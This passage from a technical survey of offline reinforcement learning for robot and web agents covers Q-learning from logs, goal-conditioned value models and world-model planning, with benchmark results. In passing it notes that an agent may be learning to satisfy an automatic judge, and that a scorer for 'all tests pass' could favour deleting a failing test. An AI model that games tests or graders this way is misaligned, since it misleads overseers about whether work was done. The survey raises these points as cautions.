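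If both runs had taken the same action at B, that action's Q value would be 1/2, and V(B) would be 1/2 for every τ. Raising τ therefore gives more weight to better actions, but each action's value is still an average over its outcomes. This requires accurate Q values. When the log has only a few outcomes for an action, a lucky outcome makes the action look like a good choice, and a high τ makes the error worse.

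In a third approach, Singh and colleagues sample several actions from a policy trained to imitate people and take the maximum estimated value over those actions alone. This can still overrate an action, but at least it is one the policy might plausibly take.

### QT-Opt and the value of further trials

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2018) showed early on that Q-learning could work with real robots and camera images, using a grasping system trained on 580,000 real grasps. The earlier grasping network of Levine, Pastor and colleagues scored each movement as if the gripper would close next. With Q-learning's recursion, a movement can also score well because it makes a later grasp easier. The QT-Opt robots learned to separate an object from its neighbours before grasping it and to try again after a failed grasp.

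The often-quoted success rate of 96% came from training on new trials as well as logged data. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), the system reached 86% when it learned only from data collected in previous experiments, and 96% after the robots made another 28,000 grasps while training continued. About 5% more data cut the failure rate from 14% to 4%. This is a much larger gain than one would expect from 5% more of the same data, and it fits the explanation that fresh trials correct overrated actions.

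### Digi-Q: phone control from a fixed log

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, applied temporal-difference learning to an agent that operates an Android phone. The agent sees screenshots and outputs commands such as a click at given coordinates. The log came from an existing agent, AutoUI, which made 1,296 runs of up to 20 steps on web-shopping tasks and either 1,008 or 1,296 runs of up to 10 steps on general tasks (the paper gives both numbers). The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each task was complete.

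The scoring network builds on LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters that processes images and text. Bai and colleagues first trained this model to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen. A click that misses its button usually changes almost nothing, so this training teaches the model to attend to the action. They then froze the model and used temporal-difference learning to train a small network on top, about 1% of the parameters.

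Finally, AutoUI proposed 16 actions for each logged screen, and the new agent learned to imitate the highest-scoring one if its estimated advantage was large enough. The table gives success rates on 96 test tasks of each kind. DigiRL, the strongest baseline, learns a value for each screen rather than for each action, so it can evaluate only the actions in the log.

| Agent | General | Web shopping |
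|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, source of the log | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Imitation of successful runs only | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, log only | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, log only | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL with fresh trials | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q performed almost as well as a method that used new trials, without using any itself. However, an automatic judge supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts, so some of the gain could come from learning to meet the judge's criteria.

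When Bai and colleagues also repeated the web-shopping experiment with direct fitting instead of temporal-difference learning, the success rate fell from 58.0% to 37.5%. They attribute the drop to the high variance of complete outcomes, which is plausible for a log of only 1,296 runs. Taking a maximum over actions can't explain the difference, because Digi-Q's targets average over actions sampled from the agent's policy.

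The other parts of the method mattered just as much. With the original LLaVA-1.5, which had not learned to predict screen changes, the success rate was 31.9%. When Bai and colleagues kept the scoring network but trained the agent by weighted imitation of the logged actions, the success rate was 19.4%, lower than AutoUI's own. Training all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model by temporal-difference learning made the scores less accurate beyond a certain amount of computation.

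### Best-of-Q: ranking a web agent's proposals

*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged. At each step, a vision-language model proposes three actions on a web page, a separate network scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. A frozen model with 3 billion parameters converts the task, the page and the proposed action into lists of numbers. Implicit Q-learning trains only the networks that turn these numbers into values. Each network has about 11 million parameters.

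Best-of-Q learns from recorded runs, but it relies on many new trials to obtain them rather than on a log left over from earlier use. Biré and colleagues first ran an agent that took its own first choice half the time and one of its other proposals the rest of the time. They trained a scorer on these runs, used it to guide new runs, added those to the log, and repeated the cycle, which produced between 9,060 and 17,250 runs for each agent.

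The test was WebVoyager, a set of 590 tasks on 15 live websites. The table gives success rates averaged over three attempts at the whole set.

| Proposing model | One proposal | Random choice of three | Best-of-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The weakest model gained the most percentage points, but the scorer removed a similar share of each model's failures (28%, 24% and 36%). A random choice among three proposals did worse than a single proposal for the two stronger models, so having more options does not explain the improvement.

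When GPT-4.1 replaced the trained scorer in ranking the 7-billion-parameter model's proposals, the success rate was 54.3%, within the margin of error of Best-of-Q's 55.7%, but the trained scorer was cheaper to run. None of these baselines is a scorer fitted directly to outcomes, so the results support ranking by a learned value but not temporal-difference learning in particular.

The scorer worked best with the agent whose runs it had learned from. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, a scorer trained on GPT-4.1's runs gave a success rate of 43.1%, and one trained on the 72-billion-parameter agent's runs gave 45.6%. This may be because a weak agent often can't follow up an action that is good for a strong agent. The agents also propose different kinds of actions, which could also explain the result. Changing the websites lowered the success rate less than changing the agent. On Google Flights,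 the success rate was 26.2% without a scorer, 42.7% with one trained on three other travel sites, and 48.3% with one trained on Google Flights itself. The difference between the last two figures is within the margin of error.

Biré and colleagues also examined a flight-booking task that the 7-billion-parameter agent always failed, treating GPT-4.1's actions as correct. The correct action was missing from the proposals in 50.3% of steps, proposed but not chosen in 36.2%, and chosen in 13.6%. They conclude that the proposals are the main bottleneck. But when the correct action was proposed, the scorer picked it only about 27% of the time, no better than choosing at random among three proposals. One task selected for its failures is weak evidence about average performance, but it shows how badly a scorer can do on a task where the agent never succeeds.

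### When direct fitting does as well

Direct fitting already has the right target when we want to predict how well the agent that produced the log will do. It also has an advantage on long tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) notes that the basic temporal-difference update carries value back only one step at a time, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that errors in the targets accumulate. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which the error grew almost exponentially with the length of the task.

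A common compromise is to follow the logged run for n steps before using an estimated value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* cites evidence that this helps on long tasks, but warns that it makes it unclear which policy the scores describe. The compromise also loses some of the stitching. In the two-run example, n = 2 would take A's target from the end of run 1, and A's score would return to 0.

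Singh and colleagues instead score actions by whether they will complete the current subtask, such as grasping an object. Their network, pretrained on about 40,000 robot runs, first identifies the subtask and then scores the actions. This improved the choice among eight proposed actions on four real-world tasks for a two-armed robot, including hanging up a shirt. However, the score doesn't measure success at the whole task, so a grip that picks up the hanger but makes the next stage impossible would still score well.

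Other robot engineers have kept direct fitting and made it more stable. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) gives the example of the large robot policy π*₀.₆, whose value model sorts complete returns into bins and predicts the probability of each bin. If success and failure were the only possible returns, this would be the same as training on copied labels with cross-entropy.

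*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) compares direct fitting with a version of implicit Q-learning on three tasks for language agents. WebShop scores are the share of requested product attributes matched. In the other two tasks, selling a car and playing Twenty Questions, agents score higher the sooner they succeed. The last two columns give results after adding synthetic runs and learning a weight for each run. Each figure is an average over 64 live trials.

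| Task | Log | Direct | Implicit | Direct, reweighted | Implicit, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen-3.5-9B | Small | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Small | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Car sales, GPT-2 | Small | 26.7 | 27.2 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Small | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Large | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
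| Car sales, GPT-2 | Large | 32.3 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 37.4 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Large | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

On the original logs, implicit Q-learning did better than direct fitting in five of the seven rows. Only four of the seven differences exceeded two standard errors, and two of those favored each method. After reweighting, direct fitting did better in six rows, two of them by more than two standard errors. Neither method was reliably better, and the choice of data made more difference than the choice of method in most rows.

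Direct fitting can even do some stitching. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, practice always began with some boxes already in place, and the test began with none. Agents trained by direct fitting combined what they had practised. Temporal-difference learning did slightly better, but the difference was much smaller than that between small and large networks. Both methods got worse quickly on the diagonal test as the number of boxes grew.

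A network can stitch without the recursion because it gives similar outputs to similar situations. If its representations of A and C were similar, direct fitting would score both actions at about 1/2. But these agents gathered their own data in a deterministic puzzle, so they could practise wherever their estimates were poor, which an agent learning from a fixed log can't do.

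## Models that take the goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned* outcome model takes the goal g as a third input and estimates Q(h,a,g), the probability of reaching g after action a in history h. One log can train such a model for thousands of goals, because hindsight relabelling treats each state a run reached as a goal it achieved. A run of 100 steps contains about 5,000 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is a training example with the later state as the goal.

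Nobody has to label these examples, but the model also needs failures, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get them.

In these methods, a goal is an observation, such as a camera image of an object on a plate. This suits robots better than coding agents, because fixing a bug can leave a repository in many different states.

### A classifier for future states

*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) trains a classifier to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random. The simplest version has four steps.

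1. Pick a state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a number of steps Δ, with probability proportional to γ^Δ, and take the state Δ steps later in the same run as the goal. Label this example 1.
3. Pick a random state from the whole log as the goal for the same s and a. Label this example 0.
4. Train a classifier C(s,a,g) on both kinds of example with cross-entropy.

Let p₊(g|s,a) be the probability that the run is at g after the random delay, and p(g) the share of all logged states that are g. With equal numbers of both labels, the best possible classifier outputs

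$$C = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p_+(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_+(g \mid s,a) = \frac{C}{1-C}\; p(g).$$

Suppose a robot wanders around a building, and 1% of its logged states are at the charger. For turning left at a junction, the charger is the goal in 40 of 1,000 positive examples and 10 of 1,000 negative examples. The classifier should output 40/50 = 0.8 for this goal. The odds are 4, and multiplying by the charger's 1% share of logged states gives a probability of 0.04. If the charger is the goal in only 5 of 1,000 positive examples for turning right, and again in 10 of 1,000 negative examples, the output is 5/15 = 1/3, the odds are 0.5, and the probability is 0.005.

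An output of 0.8 therefore means that the charger is four times as common after a left turn as in the log overall, not that the robot has an 80% chance of reaching it. The robot can ignore the charger's base frequency when choosing between left and right, because it is the same for both.

A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so the probability of seeing one particular image is effectively zero. For images, p₊ and p are therefore densities, and integrating p₊ over a set of states gives the probability of being in that set.

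The four steps estimate where the logging policy will go, whatever its goal was. If the robot was mostly heading elsewhere, 0.04 may be far below the chance for a robot whose goal is to charge. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a recursive version that estimates p₊ for a new policy from the same log.

### Being at the goal and reaching it

The probability of being at the goal, p₊, can be far below the probability of reaching it, but the two often lead to the same choice of action. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, prove that in a fully observed environment with a fixed policy and a single goal state,

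$$p_+(g \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T} \mid s]\;\cdot\; p_+(g \mid g),$$

where T is the number of steps until the first arrival and the count of visits includes the present step. The last factor measures how much time the policy spends at the goal once it has arrived. It doesn't depend on the route, so both measures rank actions in the same order.

When the goal is a region, the action most likely to reach it before a random stop may not be the one most likely to have the agent there at the stop. This is because different actions may lead to parts of the region that the agent leaves at different speeds. Suppose the goal is to have a robot's hand within 5 cm of a cup. A fast movement gets there at step 5 and overshoots after two steps, while a slow one gets there at step 20 and stays. With γ = 0.99, the fast movement has a 0.95 chance of reaching the region before the stop, against 0.82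 for the slow one. But its chance of being there at the stop is only 0.02, against 0.82 for the slow one. A goal given as a single image can cause the same problem if the image doesn't show how fast the hand is moving.

### Scoring by an inner product

The contrastive version replaces the single classifier network with two networks. One converts the state and action into a vector φ(s,a), and the other converts the goal into a vector ψ(g). Their inner product is the score, and a sigmoid turns it into the classifier's output:

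$$C(s,a,g) = \sigma\big(\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)\big), \qquad \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) \approx \log\frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

In the charger example, the inner product should be log 4 ≈ 1.39 for turning left and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for turning right. Training moves φ(s,a) towards the goals that followed and away from random ones. In a batch of 2,048 pairs, each goal can also serve as a negative example for the other 2,047 pairs, which supplies millions of negatives with little extra computation.

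Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues found in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) that this method depends heavily on details of the network. On a simulated drawer task, a small image network with three layers succeeded 81% of the time and a much larger one only 28%, apparently because the larger one overfitted. Starting the last layer with weights very close to zero raised success from 33% to 82%. With these and other changes, the method did better than all the alternatives on four of five simulated manipulation tasks. It also worked on a real robot arm that received its goal as a single image.

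### Actionable Models and artificial failures

Random goals can be too easy to reject. If a log covers many scenes, a random goal image usually shows different objects from those in the current scene, so a network can recognise most negatives without using the action.

In *Actionable Models* (2021), Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues worked on this problem at a large scale. Their log held more than 800,000 attempts by seven robot arms, collected over six months of robot time. The attempts came from experiments on 12 tasks, with success rates between 5% and 55%, and none of the policies that produced them took a goal image as input. Chebotar and colleagues knew of no earlier method of this kind that learned entirely offline.

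They cut each run at a random point and treated the part before the cut as a success at reaching the state there. Q-learning then spread these successes to earlier steps. For failures, they changed the action instead of the goal. For each logged step, they sampled a different action ã, favouring actions with high estimated values, and trained its score towards 0:

$$L = \big(Q(s,a,g) - y\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,\tilde a,g) - 0\big)^2$$

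Here y is the usual temporal-difference target. The second term reflects the assumption that a robot will miss the goal if it departs from the logged action, unless other logged runs show how it can recover. This assumption is often false, since a robot can usually reach for a cup in several ways. The scores therefore tend to be too low, as in conservative Q-learning.

The table gives results on real robots, with 50 trials for each skill.

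| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grasp the object shown in the goal image | 92% |
| Move objects to within 5 cm of their places in the image | 74% |
| Put an object into a container | 66% |

Without the artificial failures, the robots never succeeded at any of the three skills. When Chebotar and colleagues used only random goals as negatives in simulation, the agent learned just the simplest of four tasks. This is less of a problem for agents that run new trials, because their own failed attempts provide difficult negatives.

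A goal may also lie beyond the end of any single run. To connect runs, Chebotar and colleagues paired each one with a random goal from the log and used the model's estimate at the final state as the reward. If another run had gone from a similar state to that goal, the estimate would eventually rise and spread back to earlier states. Without this step, success at placing objects in containers fell from 66% to 8%.

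### Planning from random exploration

Kong and colleagues test whether training on a log of aimless wandering is enough for an agent to reach distant goals. They train two models and keep both fixed while the agent acts.

The *temporal model* scores how strongly two observations are connected over a horizon of τ steps. In the ideal case, its score is

$$G(x,y,\tau) = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{at } y \text{ exactly } \tau \text{ steps after } x)}{p(y)}.$$

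It learns this by the contrastive method, but with a fixed delay instead of a random one. The network takes the horizon τ as an input, so a single network covers all horizons. Training requires only pairs of observations, not actions. The other model, a *one-step dynamics model*, learns from logged actions to predict the next observation, x̂ₐ = F(x,a).

To score an action, the planner predicts its immediate result and calculates how much closer this brings the goal g:

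$$\Delta_{\tau}(a) = e^{G(\hat x_a,\,g,\,\tau)} - e^{G(x,\,g,\,\tau)}$$

This estimates the increase in the probability of being at the goal τ steps later, relative to the goal's base frequency. The *greedy* planner picks the action with the largest increase at any single horizon, while the *averaging* planner picks the one with the largest average increase over all horizons. The agent performs one action, observes the real result and repeats the calculation, so prediction errors don't build up over several steps.

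The averaging planner can't go in circles as long as its predictions are exact and every step improves the average, but the greedy planner can. Suppose e^G is 0.2 at a short horizon and 0.8 at a long horizon in one state, and the values are swapped in another. Moving either way raises e^G by 0.6 at one of the horizons, so the greedy planner would switch between the two states forever.

#### Why the horizon has to fit the distance

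Suppose the logged exploration was a random walk along a very long corridor, with steps of about one cell, and the goal is 10 cells away. Moving one cell closer changes the probability of being at the goal later by the following amounts.

| Horizon | Increase in probability |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.0013 |
| 33 steps | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0001 |

Over a very short horizon, the walk almost never reaches the goal from either cell, so both probabilities are close to zero. Over a very long one, the starting cell has little effect on where the walk ends up, so both probabilities approach the same value. Kong and colleagues show that in open space the best horizon grows with the square of the distance to the goal. For a goal 20 cells away, it is about 133 steps, four times as many as for a goal 10 cells away.

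When there are walls, short horizons still reflect the length of the path around them rather than the straight-line distance, and long horizons reflect which regions connect. If two rooms share a narrow doorway, a random walk's position stops depending on its starting corner long before it stops depending on its starting room.

#### Maze and manipulation results

Kong and colleagues used two mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. The agent saw either its position or an overhead image. The table gives success rates on the official tasks, and the rates for Kong and colleagues' own planners are averages over three training runs.

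| Method | Large maze, position | Giant maze, position | Large maze, image | Giant maze, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner | 92% | 76% | 91% | 39% |
| Averaging planner | 75% | 79% | 79% | 53% |
| Best alternative | 49% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The comparison is uneven because the temporal model learned from 4 million random moves between neighbouring grid points, while the position-based alternatives learned from 1 million random motor commands. On the Large maze, the greedy planner still reached 91% with a walk of 1 million moves, so the longer walk doesn't explain the gap there. But moves of a whole grid cell probably cover a maze faster than random motor commands, which would make them better training data. Trained on data from an expert that moved purposefully, one of the alternatives reached 86% on the Large maze and 68% on the Giant one.

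The greedy planner also did worse when the walk covered less of the maze. Its success rate in the Large maze fell from 92% to 56% when Kong and colleagues confined the walk to three quarters of the maze, and to 9% when they confined it to one quarter.

In the manipulation test, a robot arm had to move a cube to where it was 25 steps later in a recorded run. The averaging planner succeeded 92% of the time and the greedy one 84%, compared with 86% for the best of three planners based on world models. Training on noisy runs alone gave a 91% success rate, and training on expert runs alone gave 88%. But the noisy runs still followed a plan for moving the cube, with only one action in ten chosen completely at random. The experiment therefore shows that imperfect data can be enough, but it doesn't show that a robot arm could learn to move cubes from random exploration.

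### Scores on OGBench

OGBench is designed to test long tasks, stitching, unseen goals, poor data and chance, according to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026). Agents learn from a fixed log and then try to reach five set goals in each environment. The table gives average success rates for four methods, as reported in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026). HIQL proposes one intermediate goal and then chooses a motor command to reach it, while Choi and colleagues' method proposes a chain of intermediate goals.

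| Environment | Implicit Q-learning with a goal input | Contrastive | HIQL | Chain of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, moving point | 0% | 27% | 46% | 79% |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0% | 16% | 65% | 78% |
| One cube | 99% | 38% | 41% | 97% |
| Three cubes | 2% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Drawer, window, buttons and cube | 51% | 19% | 38% | 78% |

Adding a goal input to implicit Q-learning works almost perfectly for one cube but fails completely in the giant mazes, probably because discounted scores barely differ at long distances. With γ = 0.99, moving one step closer raises the score by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) shows in a simplified model how the network's errors can hide such small differences.

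One remedy is to treat k steps as a single step, which puts distant goals fewer steps away but makes nearby states harder to tell apart. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the best k rises with distance, much as the best horizon does in Kong and colleagues' planner. They trained one network on many values of k, and its average success rate beat HIQL's by 25 percentage points. They also describe this as a 73% improvement, which implies an average success rate of about 59%.

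Averages hide large differences between goals. In the large point maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that one method succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on two of the five goals, but 0% and 3% on two others. On one goal in a large maze for a simulated humanoid, none of 13 methods exceeded 9%. Puzzles are also difficult. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 11 general offline methods on a robotic version of Lights Out with 16 buttons, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. None exceeded 50% on any of the five tasks.

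Chance causes a different kind of failure. Some OGBench mazes have portals that send the agent to one of three exits at random. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents come to rely on these portals because a few lucky runs in the log make them look like good routes.

The way many of these methods learn makes the problem worse. HIQL, for example, uses an expectile loss to fit each state's value directly to the value of the next state. Because it doesn't score actions separately, it treats a lucky exit as if the agent had chosen it. If one exit leads straight to the goal and the other two are dead ends, the portal's true value is 0.33, but with τ = 0.9 the loss is smallest when the estimated value is 0.82. An agent would then prefer the portal to a reliable detour with a discounted value of 0.7.

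Bae and colleagues instead look for places where logged runs diverge and plan routes that avoid any branch from which the goal can't be reached. This rules out the bad portal, but it can also rule out a route that succeeds 99% of the time and hits a dead end the other 1%.

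## Predicting the next observation first, then scoring it

Kong and colleagues' planner works in two stages. One model predicts the observation that an action will lead to, and another scores that observation against the goal. Many robot and web agents take this indirect route to an outcome estimate. If P̂ is the world model's probability for each possible next history and V̂ is the scorer's estimate of success from there, the action's estimated success probability is

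$$\hat Q(h,a) = \sum_{h'} \hat P(h' \mid h,a)\,\hat V(h').$$

Suppose a click has an 80% chance of opening the checkout page and a 20% chance of opening an error page, and the scorer gives these pages success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The click then scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Most of the systems below predict a single next observation and score only that, which would give 0.6.

### What the extra step gains and costs

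Training a world model doesn't require outcome labels, so every logged step is a training example, even if the run failed or nobody recorded its goal. The same world model works for a new goal with a new scorer, or just a new goal image.

Predicting the next observation can also expose side effects. An outcome model for the goal "all tests pass" may give a high score to deleting a failing test, and the score alone doesn't reveal the deletion. A predicted list of changed files would show it, which is why some engineers use world models to forecast harm.

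The main drawback is that the model also has to learn things that don't affect the outcome. After a shopper adds an item to a basket, most of the page stays the same, so a model trained to reproduce the page gets most of its score from menus and product descriptions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Editing World Model* that language agents should not predict tool responses at all. Search results depend on changing web content and hidden rankings, and terminal output depends on the state of the machine. They consider such responses hard to predict, and the predictions of little use when the real tool will soon respond anyway. This is convincing for reading a file, but when an agent sends an email, the real response comes too late to prevent a mistake.

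Errors also accumulate when a model predicts several steps by feeding each prediction back in as input. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never repaired, a 20-step prediction has a 67% chance of being entirely right, and a 50-step prediction 36%. Real errors can do less damage than this because many concern irrelevant details, or more because one wrong prediction gives the model an unfamiliar input for the next. Kong and colleagues' planner replans after every real observation, which removes past prediction errors but not those within the plan being evaluated.

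### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning with image features

A world model can avoid some irrelevant detail by predicting features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 22 million videos and images to predict the missing parts of videos. They then froze its encoder, which turns images into features, and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot's actions change those features. This second network has about 300 million parameters.

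Its training data was under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of runs in which people remotely controlled a robot arm. The roughly 23,000 runs included successes and failures. The training used no task or outcome labels and had four steps.

1. Take a 4-second clip, split it into 16 frames, and encode each frame.
2. Calculate the action between two frames as the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening, which takes seven numbers.
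3. Predict the next frame's features from the frames, gripper states and actions so far. The loss is the average absolute difference from the real features.
4. Predict two steps ahead by feeding the first prediction back in, and add the error at the second step to the loss. This is meant to limit the accumulation of errors.

To choose an action, the planner encodes an image of the goal as z_g and looks for the action sequence that minimises

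$$E(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat z(a_{1:T}) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where ẑ is the predicted features after T actions. It samples candidates from a bell curve, keeps the best ones, fits a new curve to them, and repeats. The robot performs the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data, and a planner can exploit a model's errors on unfamiliar actions.

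They tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, an imitation policy pretrained on more than a million robot runs and then trained further on all of Droid, with hindsight relabelling.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
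| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, so most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The grasping rates are harder to interpret because the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though picking it up requires a grasp. The tests presumably differed in their starting positions, their goal images or what counted as success.

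Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing one action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Part of this gap could be due to V-JEPA 2-AC evaluating more candidates. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites separate evidence for predicting features, a study which found that training a video model on prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes its features informative about actions.

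These results hardly test how errors accumulate. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one step ahead. For pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate goal images, and the robot switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, so Assran and colleagues tried several positions before choosing one.

E is a distance, not a probability of success. A picture of a cup hovering over a plate may look much like the goal whether or not the gripper is about to drop it. Turning distances into probabilities would require comparing them with recorded outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026) describes another remedy from earlier work, which shapes the features so that distances approximate goal-conditioned values. V-JEPA 2-AC also predicts only one future for each action. Its loss pushes predictions toward the median of the possible values,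 so a 40% chance of dropping the cup might leave no trace in the prediction.

### Larger models and clearer differences between actions

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) applied the same approach to 6,692 hours of robot data, about 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. The data cover 12 types of robot and include the QT-Opt grasps. The largest model has 8 billion parameters. Half of the training loss comes from predictions based on the model's own earlier predictions.

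Prediction error on held-out runs fell predictably as training compute increased, and models with lower error planned better in simulation. On a real robot arm, larger models were also better at grasping, lifting and placing objects, given only one goal image per task. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. But all these models share one encoder and one training method, so lower prediction error may not mean better planning when comparing different kinds of world models.

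Distant goals remain difficult. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Planning with single motor commands succeeded at most 1% of the time when the goal was two maze cells away. Planning with learned skills, which stand for short sequences of commands, succeeded 71–90% of the time at one cell but only 3–11% at four. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, so accumulated errors may not be the only cause.

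A world model can also have a low average error and still be useless for choosing actions, if it predicts nearly the same result for all of them. To prevent this, *Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains the model so that the action can be recovered from the change in features. It planned successfully 15 percentage points more often than the best alternative on a simulated cube task, and about 5 and 6 points more often on two other tasks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines action recovery with a loss that ties the features to physical position and motion. Adding that loss improved planning on all four tasks tested.

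*Two Actions from One State* (2026) changes the training data instead, using examples that show what happens after different actions from the same state. Adding these examples to an existing world model's training data raised its success rate from 66% to 76% on a cube task, but by only 2 points on two other tasks. Real robots can seldom provide such examples.

### Comparing web actions by their results

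Logs of web agents also usually lack examples of different actions taken from the same page, because each run records only the action the agent took. A model can learn from such a log what usually comes next without learning how clicking "Save" differs from clicking "Cancel". *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (Li, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on pages where the log contains several actions.

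They found these pages without running new trials. Different runs in their log, recorded on copies of real kinds of website, often passed through the same page. They merged the identical pages, which joined separate runs into a graph where some pages have several outgoing actions, each with a recorded result. This gave them 7,730 decision points and 30,920 training pairs from 2,839 runs. Like stitching, merging can go wrong when two pages look identical but the website's hidden state differs.

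The 8-billion-parameter world model reads the task, the history, the current page and one action, then describes the result. Another language model, the judge, sees the description and two pages, one produced by that action and the other by a different action from the same starting page. The world model gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the right page, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting. Since the judge doesn't see the action or the starting page, the description must contain whatever distinguishes the two results, but it can leave out what they share.

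The judge picked correctly on 80.8% of held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. WebDreamer, the best existing web world model, reached 74.5%. When Li and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data to reproduce the whole next page, accuracy was 47.8%, no better than guessing. Because the judge had also supplied the training rewards, they repeated the test with two other judges, and the lead over WebDreamer shrank from 6.3 points to 4.4 and 3.2. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 875 pairs, and at that size the smallest lead is less than two standard errors.

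Better descriptions are useful only if they improve the choice of action. WebPRMBench tests this with web pages, each with one preferred action and four rejected ones. Li and colleagues gave predicted results to a scorer with 7 billion parameters and compared that scorer with others given only the actions. The last column shows how often a scorer ranked the preferred action above all four others.

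| Scorer | Preferred action beats one other | Preferred action beats all four |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 82.0% | 55.8% |
| With next pages predicted by WebWorld | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| With Li and colleagues' descriptions | 89.4% | 72.7% |
| WebArbiter, actions only, trained to reason | 89.2% | 74.6% |

The first three scorers had the same base model and training examples, so the improvement from 55.8% to 72.7% is good evidence that predicted results help. However, WebArbiter learned to reason about the actions before choosing, and did about as well without predicting the next page. Predictions also don't always help. For a scorer with no extra training, WebWorld's pages lowered accuracy in the first column from 77.6% to 75.6%, while Li and colleagues' descriptions raised it to 80.1%.

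They also tested complete runs on WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o as the agent. It completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it ranked five proposals, and 28.5% when it also saw the predicted result of each proposal. These rates correspond to 23, 36 and 47 tasks out of 165. The last gain, 11 tasks, is about 1.4 standard errors. The training runs came from the same family of websites as the test tasks, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar sites.

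### Revising an action before taking it

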